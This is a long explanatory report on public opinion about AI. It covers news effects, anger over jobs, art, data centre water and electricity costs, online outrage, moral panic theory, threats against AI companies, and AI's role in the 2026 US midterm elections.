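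News coverage that warns about AI fakes may reduce readers' trust in journalism. In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 658 Dutch participants that those who read alarming articles about how AI can mass-produce convincing falsehoods trusted journalism less. The researchers had expected these readers to grow unsure what to believe and turn to professional journalism for facts, but the readers did not become more uncertain. This is one experiment in one country, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

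### What happened when people chose their own news

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, studied ordinary news reading. They questioned a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750. They also used software to rate how positive or negative 2,056 news articles were about ChatGPT.

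They estimated what each person had seen by multiplying the number of days a week she used each news outlet by the number of articles about ChatGPT it had published in the four weeks before the survey, then adding up the results. For example, a woman who read a newspaper six days a week when it had run 30 such articles, and a website two days a week when it had run 10, would score 6 × 30 + 2 × 10 = 200. They also calculated a version for tone, in which they multiplied each outlet's contribution to the score by how favourable its articles were.

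People with higher exposure scores were more likely to have heard of ChatGPT. In the researchers' model, people who hadn't heard of it had a 45% chance of hearing about it by the next survey if their exposure was fairly low, and a 54% chance if it was fairly high. But exposure didn't predict whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, or how much they thought it would change society. Ratings on the better-or-worse question averaged 3.58 out of 7 in the first survey and 3.59 in the last.

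This fits agenda-setting better than persuasion, since people seem to have learned from the news that ChatGPT existed, but not what to think of it. However, in an American panel survey, Brewer and his co-authors found that use of technology news predicted how people's support for AI changed over time. With one result on each side, panel studies haven't settled whether news changes opinions about AI.

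### Why the experiments and the Dutch panel disagree

The Dutch researchers may have missed a real effect because their measure of exposure was rough. The woman with a score of 200 might have read every article about ChatGPT or none of them. The researchers also asked about her reading habits only once, in a survey at the start. Random errors of this kind make a real link look weaker than it is. The tone of Dutch coverage also barely changed in 2023, and the researchers found no sign of the media panic they were looking for. If coverage was similar across most outlets, readers had little difference to react to.

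A second explanation is selective exposure, which means that people choose news that suits their interests and opinions. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans and found that people who followed technology news or watched science fiction were more likely to support AI image generators. This news and fiction may have led them to like the technology, or they may have chosen it because they already liked technology. An experiment that assigns articles removes this choice, so even people who would never have opened an article read it. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson let some participants switch away from partisan American television programmes and found that the programmes had less effect on that group as a whole. Articles about AI probably also have less effect when people are free to skip them.

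Competing messages may also cancel out. In Bingaman's experiment, people who read both the hopeful and the alarming sentence averaged 2.55, between the other two groups, though the differences were too small to be sure of. If the effects in Palm's experiment simply added up, a reader would need two hopeful articles to offset each alarming one. CARMA's sample of news from the first half of 2026 had about 1.7 positive articles for every negative one, so on those assumptions mostly favourable coverage could still leave readers slightly more worried. The assumptions are strong, though, since real articles differ and the tenth one a person reads probably has less effect than the first.

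Most people have already heard many claims about AI, so one more article may be less likely to change their minds. Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues (2023), in *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?*, ran experiments in Belgium on government uses of AI and found that existing attitudes towards government, privacy and AI mattered more than the information participants received.

These effects may also fade, but the AI experiments measured opinions right after the reading, and the evidence from other topics conflicts. Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese (2011), in *Getting Real*, found that framing effects were surprisingly persistent after two weeks. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, found that when people met opposing messages some time apart, most gave more weight to the latest one. A reader's opinion of AI may therefore depend a good deal on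 the last article they read.

Whether small effects add up depends on how fast they fade. Suppose a person reads one alarming article a week and each lowers her opinion of AI by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. If 80% of any shift survives until the following week, the total drop grows towards 0.5 points (0.1 ÷ 0.2). If only 20% survives, it levels off at about 0.13. An experiment that ends after ten minutes can't measure how much of the shift survives the week. Small effects of human-like wording might build up in the same way.

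A better test would randomly vary real news coverage. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Over the following week, the number of Twitter posts about those subjects rose by about 63% of a normal day's volume. The study focused more on how much people talked about a subject than on what they believed, and nobody appears to have tried such an experiment with AI. By doing so and surveying the outlets' regular readers before the stories and again a month later, researchers could measure how coverage affects people who are free to ignore it.

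## How anger about AI arises and spreads

Most experiments on AI news measured how much good or harm people expect from AI, but outrage also involves blaming someone. Americans who are angry about AI blame employers, technology companies, electricity suppliers and the officials who approve data centres. Some of their complaints are much better supported by evidence than others.

### Young people's anger

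Some of the most detailed figures on anger about AI cover Americans aged 14 to 29. For Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), pollsters asked more than 1,500 of them whether AI made them feel each of five emotions. The table shows the share who agreed. Gallup didn't report a 2025 figure for curiosity.

| AI makes me feel | 2025 | 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | People who never use AI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
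| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Curious | – | 49% | 69% | 28% |

Young people used AI about as often as they had a year earlier, and daily users were no angrier than before, so the rise in anger came mainly from people who use AI less. Excitement among daily users did fall by 18 points. Non-users may be angry because they see AI's drawbacks and get none of its benefits, or they may avoid AI because they are angry.

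### What people are angry about

Gallup didn't ask young people why they were angry, but Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that AI was worsening the prospects of entry-level workers. His suggestion fits another Gallup finding, that the share of employed young people who thought AI's risks at work outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year. Employers have encouraged this view. According to Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, US companies cited AI as a reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026. That may not be the real reason, since automation sounds better to investors than falling sales.

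Artists are angry about losing work and about how companies got their training data. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. Artists with strong feelings may have been more likely to take part, but that probably doesn't fully explain such high figures. The complaint that companies took creative work without asking is largely true, but it is less clear whether they broke the law. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not build a library from pirated copies. Three months later the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the case.

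"Slop" is the usual word for AI-made text, pictures and videos that people find cheap and unwanted. For *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments from January 2023 to October 2025 that contained the phrase "AI slop". They found four themes, and one post could touch on several.

- Defects in the content came up 305 times. Users described merged bodies, fake news and cartoon kittens in blenders.
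- Complaints about the platforms that keep recommending slop came up 110 times.
- Resistance came up 103 times. Users named people to blame, for example, or described trying to block slop.
- Entertainment came up 80 times, and in 68 of these cases users said they enjoyed it.

The sample left out people who like AI videos and don't call them slop, so the study shows what critics object to, not how many people object. Slop has an audience. One AI-made video about a heartbroken ginger cat had 186.5 million views, although Reddit users suspect that bots inflate such counts.

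People also resent having AI imposed on them. Some Reddit users in the slop study had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times, or erased ten years of viewing history, and still got AI videos. At work, according to Luccioni and LaCroix, some companies track how much their employees use AI and penalise those who don't use their full allowance. In May 2026 a Florida property executive, Gloria Caulfield, told graduating students that AI was the next industrial revolution, and they booed her. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* quotes Avriel Epps, a University of California professor, as saying that AI may be here to stay, but that it isn't inevitable in every aspect of people's lives. Better AI wouldn't necessarily satisfy people who object to having no choice about using it.

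### Data centres and water

Complaints about data centres are the easiest to check, because water and electricity use can be measured. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 39% of Americans said data centres were bad for the environment and 4% said they were good for it.

One widely repeated claim about water was badly wrong. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. That would be enough water for 88 million people, more than four times the population of Chile. The blogger Andy Masley pointed out the error in November 2025. Hao had compared a figure in litres with one that was really in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. She acknowledged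 the mistake and corrected it.

Even the corrected figure is large. Google's plans allowed for up to 169 litres a second, or about 14.6 million litres a day. That is 166 litres for each resident, close to what people in Chilean cities use at home, so at its maximum the data centre would have used about as much water as everyone in the district, during a long drought. Masley thought typical use would be nearer a fifth of the district's, because data centres seldom use all the water their permits allow. Residents had been protesting for years before the book came out, so their anger didn't depend on Hao's mistake. In 2024, after a court partly reversed the project's approval, Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

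In the United States as a whole, data centres use little water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that they directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or 48 million gallons a day. That is roughly 0.1% of the 39 billion or so gallons that American public water systems supply each day. The power plants that supply data centres consumed another 211 billion gallons, though mostly not from public water systems. These figures cover all data centres, not only those that run AI, and the laboratory expected them to grow quickly.

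In some towns, though, data centres can use a large share of the water. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. People learned this only after the city had spent over a year in court trying to keep the figure from a newspaper. Until then, residents who assumed the worst had little information to check their fears against.

A single chatbot prompt uses very little water. Reddit users in the slop study made claims such as "Imagine wasting several gallons of water to trick a bunch of grandmas." Google said in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. At that rate, three gallons would cover more than 40,000 prompts. Google left out the water used at power plants, and making a video takes far more computing than answering a question, so the gap between the claims and actual use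 is smaller for slop videos. Even so, someone who gives up chatbots to save water would save more by taking a slightly shorter shower.

### Electricity bills

The complaint about electricity has more support. In the same Pew survey, 38% said data centres raised home energy costs and 6% said they had a good effect on those costs. Whether data centres do raise costs depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has.

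Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power lines and other fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of those costs. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the utility doesn't need any new equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.3 cents for everyone. If the utility has to spend an extra $400 million a year on new equipment and spreads that over all its customers, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour rises to 11.7 cents.

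Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. But supply has become tight in the area covered by PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The price of these payments, set in a yearly auction, rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for 2025–26, more than 60% of the total, to existing and expected data centres. The next two auctions ended at the highest price the rules allowed.

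A household in PJM's area that blames data centres for part of a higher bill is probably right. But utilities have also raised prices to replace old lines and repair storm damage, so the same complaint may be wrong elsewhere.

### How outrage spreads online

The best-known research on online outrage comes from the psychologists William Brady, Molly Crockett and their colleagues. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people, using software trained on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage. When a person's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter also found that likes and shares encourage outrage.

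An effect of 2% to 3% is small. Someone who usually writes ten outraged tweets a day would write about 10.3. The researchers argue that such effects can add up over time, especially for politicians and others with many followers. But they found that likes had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, which limits how much the effect can build up.

Readers also overestimate how angry other people are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues messaged people who had just tweeted about American politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had been. In three studies, the guesses were about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than the writers' own ratings. Readers didn't overestimate how happy the writers were. Readers who used social media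 more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, though the link was weak.

In a further experiment, the team showed 600 people one of two simulated news feeds. The tweets' writers had reported the same amount of outrage in both, but one feed consisted of tweets whose outrage readers tended to misjudge. People who saw that feed thought the whole network was angrier. Carriere's *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (2026) reproduced the results after correcting an error that had duplicated some of the data. The writers may have played down their anger because a university was asking about it.

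Outrage also draws people into the news. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, analysed 397,897 videos that major South Korean and American news channels posted on YouTube in 2024. They used software to estimate, from each video's title and thumbnail, how likely the video was to condemn someone's morals. The table compares videos that clearly condemned someone with videos that clearly didn't, after adjusting for differences such as channel and length.

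| | Views | Likes | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 4% more | 16% more | 73% more |
| United States | 94% more | 128% more | 204% more |

The researchers didn't assign titles at random, so they can't show that condemnation caused the extra comments. In the American data, condemning videos were often about Donald Trump's criminal trial, which people would have argued about under any title.

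None of these three studies was about AI. It's reasonable to expect that likes encourage angry posts about chatbots as they do angry posts about a Supreme Court nominee, but this is an extrapolation. People may also be better at judging anger about AI, because fewer of them see the issue as a fight between two political parties.

Koyama and colleagues come closest to testing the idea on an AI-related subject. They collected 798 Reddit posts about data centres and 102,328 comments, and used an AI model to label each post as for, against or neutral. Posts against data centres outnumbered posts in favour by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments in total, or more than three times as many per post. Posts with emotional or provocative political framing got the most engagement, while points about water and power were scattered across less active discussions. This fits the YouTube results,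 but it's also only a correlation. The figures also overstate the opposition somewhat, because they counted news of a rejected data centre as a post against data centres, and some comments under critical posts probably disagreed with the post.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured rudeness, which overlaps with outrage but isn't the same thing. They used an AI model to label posts from 21 Reddit communities for supporting, opposing or arguing about AI, and from four general AI communities. The model labeled 30.0% of the posts in the first group as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people want to leave, compared with 4.4% in the general communities. In the communities that support AI, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose it, while about the same share of toxic posts in the general communities attacked AI systems and companies. The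 21 communities supplied a fifth of all the posts but more than three-fifths of the toxic ones, so people who spend their time there will see far more hostility than most people who discuss AI.

### Is it a moral panic?

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of Britain's reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In the pattern he described, a fairly minor incident gets sensational coverage, and public figures condemn the culprits, whom Cohen called "folk devils", as a threat to society. Experts offer explanations, and the authorities bring in new rules or harsher policing that may outlast the alarm. In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and his colleagues argued that during unstable times, such panics turn public frustration away from deeper failures. Newspapers largely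 chose the culprits in 1972, but according to *Social media and moral panics* (2020), social media users can build their own supply of news, and algorithms feed their existing dislikes.

Luccioni and LaCroix think AI has set off an unusual moral panic. In the panics Cohen described, outsiders such as politicians and editors stirred up alarm about powerless young people. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the heads of AI companies stir up much of the alarm about AI, and that its target is an imaginary all-powerful machine. Like earlier critics, they think this alarm helps the companies by advertising them and distracting from present harms.

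Luccioni and LaCroix partly blame the moral panic about AI on the vagueness of the word "AI", which covers chatbots, surveillance cameras, data centres and machines that don't exist yet. Protesters have carried pictures of killer robots alongside statistics about how much water chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that protesting against "AI" as a single thing supports the companies' story that it acts by itself, which shields the managers who made the decisions. They call people's worries genuine and justified, but want critics to say which system and which company they mean.

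Sociologists have criticised the idea of moral panic for decades, and some of their objections apply to anger about AI. In 1986 P. A. J. Waddington pointed out that Hall and his colleagues had no standard for deciding when a reaction was out of proportion. Luccioni and LaCroix don't measure proportion either. The anger over Hao's original water figure was out of proportion to the facts, but the anger over electricity prices in PJM's area may not be. In 1995 Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued that modern folk devils, the groups blamed in a moral panic, can often answer back in the media. AI companies are among the richest in the world and can do so more easily than groups of teenagers can.

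The evidence for a panic is also mixed. The Dutch researchers found no sign of one in news about ChatGPT in 2023, and the Zurich experiments suggest that warnings of extinction don't make individuals care less about present harms. Opponents of data centres on Reddit mostly made specific complaints, which is unusual for a panic in Cohen's sense. Koyama and colleagues found that 42.8% of the opposition concerned the use of resources such as water and power, and 34.2% concerned secrecy and disputes over where to build.

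### Protests, threats and attacks

Some opponents of AI have turned to threats and violence. One case is the alleged petrol-bomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* story *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that police found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. A Newswav story describes a second alleged incident, involving a firearm, at Altman's home within days.

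Five days after the fire attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that someone was going to kill one of the company's executives. The police made no arrest. The same month, according to the *Journal*, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin the children of its staff. San Francisco police records show several other threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

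Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* for the technology site Futurism, reported that protesters ransacked an AI laboratory in September and left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers". Luccioni and LaCroix identify the target as Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the attack illustrates their point that people attack whatever "AI" is nearby. They also mention activists who threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings in the United States. An arrest at a meeting isn't evidence of violence, so the arrests shouldn't be counted together with the threats.

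McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reviews anti-AI violence so far. The known cases are frightening but few. In a Rutgers survey, 30% of Americans said they were angry about AI. That would amount to about 80 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone.

### Anger as a signal

Anger can show outsiders that something is wrong. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 American election year, and that the most hostile networks then magnified the reaction. If anger about AI works the same way, a sudden rise usually means that something has happened, but the size of the rise is a poor guide to how serious the event was.

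Suppose, for example, that half of all proposed data centres would raise local electricity bills, and that residents protest against 80% of those that would and 40% of those that wouldn't. A project that draws a protest then has a 67% chance of raising bills, compared with 50% for all proposed projects. If social media makes people angrier everywhere, so that residents protest against 95% of the harmful projects and 90% of the harmless ones, the 67% falls to 51%. The residents near the harmful projects are just as right as before, but officials can no longer learn much from protests about which projects are harmful.

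Anger can still be useful when it leads someone to check. Residents of Cerrillos forced a court to review Google's plans, and a newspaper's persistence led to the release of a figure that the city of The Dalles had wanted to keep secret. Companies can learn from anger too. Before the boos in May, executives at several leading AI companies had told Axios that they were surprised by how negative public opinion was. Anger also shows what people think is unfair, and measurements of water or electricity use can't settle questions of fairness. An illustrator who objects to a company copying her drawings may have her facts right, and a court ruling that the copying was legal wouldn't show that her anger was mistaken.

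In the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, Crockett warns that social media companies can influence which movements succeed by amplifying moral outrage, which plays a crucial part in social and political change. Several of the companies that people are angry at over AI, including Meta and Google, also run the platforms where people express that anger. No study of AI content appears to have tested whether those platforms amplify or dampen criticism of their owners.

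## Political incentives and the 2026 US midterm elections

Politicians also pass on claims about AI, choosing those that might win votes. On November 3, 2026, halfway through President Donald Trump's term, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Trump's Republicans suffered widespread losses. Data centres were among the main campaign issues.

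### Why candidates took up AI

Most Americans were worried about AI well before 2026, but a widely shared worry alone gives a candidate little to campaign on. Candidates want an issue that separates them from their opponents and lets them promise something specific.

Data centres made AI a local issue for candidates, because each one is built in a particular county and local and state officials decide on its permits and tax breaks. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed an AI data centre in their own community. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) describes two later polls with similar results, one by the climate news site Heatmap (75% opposed) and one by Fox News (70%). When Fox asked opponents for their reasons, energy and water came first, and dislike of AI was far down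 the list. A candidate who campaigned against data centres could therefore win over voters who liked chatbots.

Candidates could also campaign against the rich. In Ohio, the former Democratic senator Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement claiming that the Republican senator Jon Husted had given $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires" building data centres. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that voters saw builders getting tax breaks while their own electricity bills went up. That complaint let Democrats combine their two main themes, prices and corruption.

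Campaigns test such messages before they pay to broadcast them. *Views of AI and data centers*, from the progressive pollster Navigator Research, tested two replies to the argument that America needs data centres to compete with countries like China. The reply that technology companies should pay their fair share, without passing costs on to consumers, had a net rating of +44. The reply that the country should slow or stop construction, because data centres drain energy, harm health and enrich billionaires, had a net rating of +4. These tests measure whether a claim persuades people, not whether it is true, so hearing a claim in many advertisements is little reason to believe it.

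### How a party divide opened

As recently as 2025, AI divided the parties less than many other scientific subjects did. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a random panel of American adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to people. AI scientists were rated worst, mainly because people thought their work was having unintended consequences. But political ideology and media habits predicted opinions of climate science, and of science in general, much better than opinions of AI. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

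In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

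In autumn 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried. The table combines answers from Ipsos's October poll for ABC News and YouGov's September opt-in poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is bad for society | ABC News | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk that AI will increase economic inequality | ABC News | 66% | 57% | 36% |
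| High risk that people will lose the ability to make decisions without AI | ABC News | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC News | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 45% | 29% |

This is partisan sorting, in which supporters of different parties come to hold different views on a subject. The widest gap in the table, 30 points, is on economic inequality, which the parties argued about long before ChatGPT. The gap is 13 points on losing the ability to make decisions, a newer worry. Some people are probably applying their party's older views to AI.

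Age differences between the parties explain little of the divide. Young adults lean Democratic, and in the October poll 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But if people under 30 made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, that 10-point difference, multiplied by the 12-point gap between the age groups, would account for only about one of the 16 points between the parties.

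Lower use of AI doesn't explain why Democrats worry about it more than Republicans do. *The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026. The difference becomes insignificant when the researchers compare people with similar education, and reverses when they also compare people in similar jobs and industries. But education and occupation didn't account for the party difference in how likely people thought AI was to displace them from their jobs.

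Opinion on AI is still only partly sorted by party. Nearly half of Republicans thought AI was bad for society, and majorities in both parties saw a high risk of it destroying many jobs. In May the *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *One Issue Uniting Democrats and Republicans* (2026), described unease about AI as shared by both parties.

The parties disagree more about whom to trust with AI. Democrats are now less confident than Republicans in government regulation of it, the reverse of 2024. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it very or extremely important for the United States to lead the world in AI, a goal that Trump has adopted.

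### Whether leaders led or followed

Political scientists disagree about how voters come to divide over an issue. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that on race, politicians took up new positions first and the public followed. Saunders describes a less top-down process in *AIPolitics 18*. As party leaders moved apart in the late twentieth century, people who already held consistently left-wing or right-wing views could more easily see which party matched them, and joined it.

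On data centres, voters seem to have moved before politicians did. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg said the opposition was in substance "a very much bottom up, organic movement", and Alexander's state representative told him that angry residents had alerted her to the subject. Republican candidates then moved away from their president, who strongly supported data centres. They would have had no reason to do so if voters had simply copied their leaders. Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on building data centres, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered them to meet new standards on water, electricity and costs. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor Josh Shapiro called his opponent the "number one fan of data centers", while she blamed him for the ones in people's backyards.

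Party loyalty still affected how strongly people objected. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, a July poll found that 53% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. (The pollster is called Public First, but it is not the super PAC network of that name.)

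By contrast, Democrats and Republicans changed places on trust in the government soon after a Republican became president. The change is understandable, since presidents appoint regulators, but it reflects people's opinions of Trump more than their opinions of AI. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used repeated surveys of the same people and found that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's positions. Schneier argues in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* that parties also define themselves against each other. Democrats in Congress demanded that DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, stop using AI, while saying they supported lawful uses of it.

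Interviewing the same people repeatedly could separate these explanations for AI as well. If people who disliked AI in 2024 later became Democrats, they were choosing a party based on their views. If people who were already Democrats came to dislike AI, they were more likely to be following their party, although they could also have been reacting to layoffs or electricity bills. Most published polls use a new sample each time, so they can't be used to distinguish these groups.

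### Two super PAC networks

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The AI industry's money went mainly to two rival super PAC networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. The group started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that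 Dario Amodei gave Public First's super PACs $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections.

Sources count the money differently, partly because they stopped counting on different days. The table shows the main sums.

| Spending | Amount | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests | $79 million | Stan, citing the tracker Tech Influence Watch, November 5 |
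| The two networks in primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge, October 29 |
| The two networks for or against Alex Bores | $21.3 million | Sledge, October 29 |
| The same race | Over $8.1 million against, about $15 million for | Stan, November 5 |
| AI money for Senator Darline Graham | $4.5 million | Newsweek, November 4 |
| Leading the Future's super PACs for Graham | $4.8 million | Stan, November 5 |
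| Democratic-aligned advertising against data centres | $140 million | Newsweek, November 4 |

On either count, more than a quarter of the $79 million went to one primary, in which Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. A network can influence legislators without defeating many candidates, because those who see one colleague under attack may decide that regulating AI isn't worth the trouble.

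Bores lost in June, although his supporters at Public First outspent his opponents at Leading the Future by almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat was a weak warning to other legislators against taking that position.

Voters in such a race may learn little about AI from the advertising. Fairshake spent about $10 million against the congresswoman Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary, and its advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency. Viewers also can't tell from names such as "Leading the Future" and "Public First" that AI executives and investors are paying for the advertisements.

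After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. They may also have preferred safe seats because helping a likely winner is a cheap way to gain an ally in Congress. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

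The groups attacking data centres spent $140 million, nearly twice as much as the AI super PACs, although their total depends on whether it includes advertisements that mentioned data centres only in passing.

### How people voted

Among competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where its super PACs supported the Republican senator, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about Trump's data centre than about people's living costs. Andrews won, in a state that seldom elects Democrats to the Senate. In Ohio, Brown beat Husted, who had sponsored a bill, which did not pass, to stop data centre builders from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to households and small businesses.

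According to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), Democrats who promised moratoriums on new data centres won the governorships of Georgia, Ohio and Texas. In Texas, Abbott lost even though he had toughened his own position on data centres. Voters also decided on local proposals to restrict or block data centres, mostly in Ohio and Illinois, and sided against the data centres in 40 of 41 cases, by Stan's count.

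The local votes are the clearest evidence of what people think about data centres, because a ballot measure concerns only that issue, while someone choosing a senator has to weigh abortion, prices, Trump and much else. The 41 places weren't typical, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Still, the results fit the polls. If seven in ten residents of an average town oppose a data centre nearby, almost every such measure should pass.

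The results also differ from Navigator's message test, in which the argument for slowing or stopping construction drew barely as much support as opposition. People may oppose a nationwide halt but still vote to keep a data centre out of their own town. The local measures also included restrictions short of a ban.

### Whether AI decided any races

Newsweek went further and called the AI industry one of the big losers of the midterms. It had scored every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster"), based on votes and public statements. By the day after the election, 15 House Republicans had lost their seats, and 13 of them were boosters. Newsweek concluded that the lawmakers most supportive of AI had been the most likely to lose.

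That conclusion also depends on the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, because the 87% could simply reflect how common boosters are in the party. Newsweek doesn't give that share, but it reports that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres, which it calls "Lean Booster", while Democrats averaged 1.97.

The table shows what to expect if defeats had nothing to do with AI, under three assumptions about how many House Republicans were boosters.

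| Boosters among all House Republicans | Boosters expected among 15 losers | Chance of 13 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 9 | 3% |
| 75% | 11 | 24% |
| 85% | 13 | 60% |

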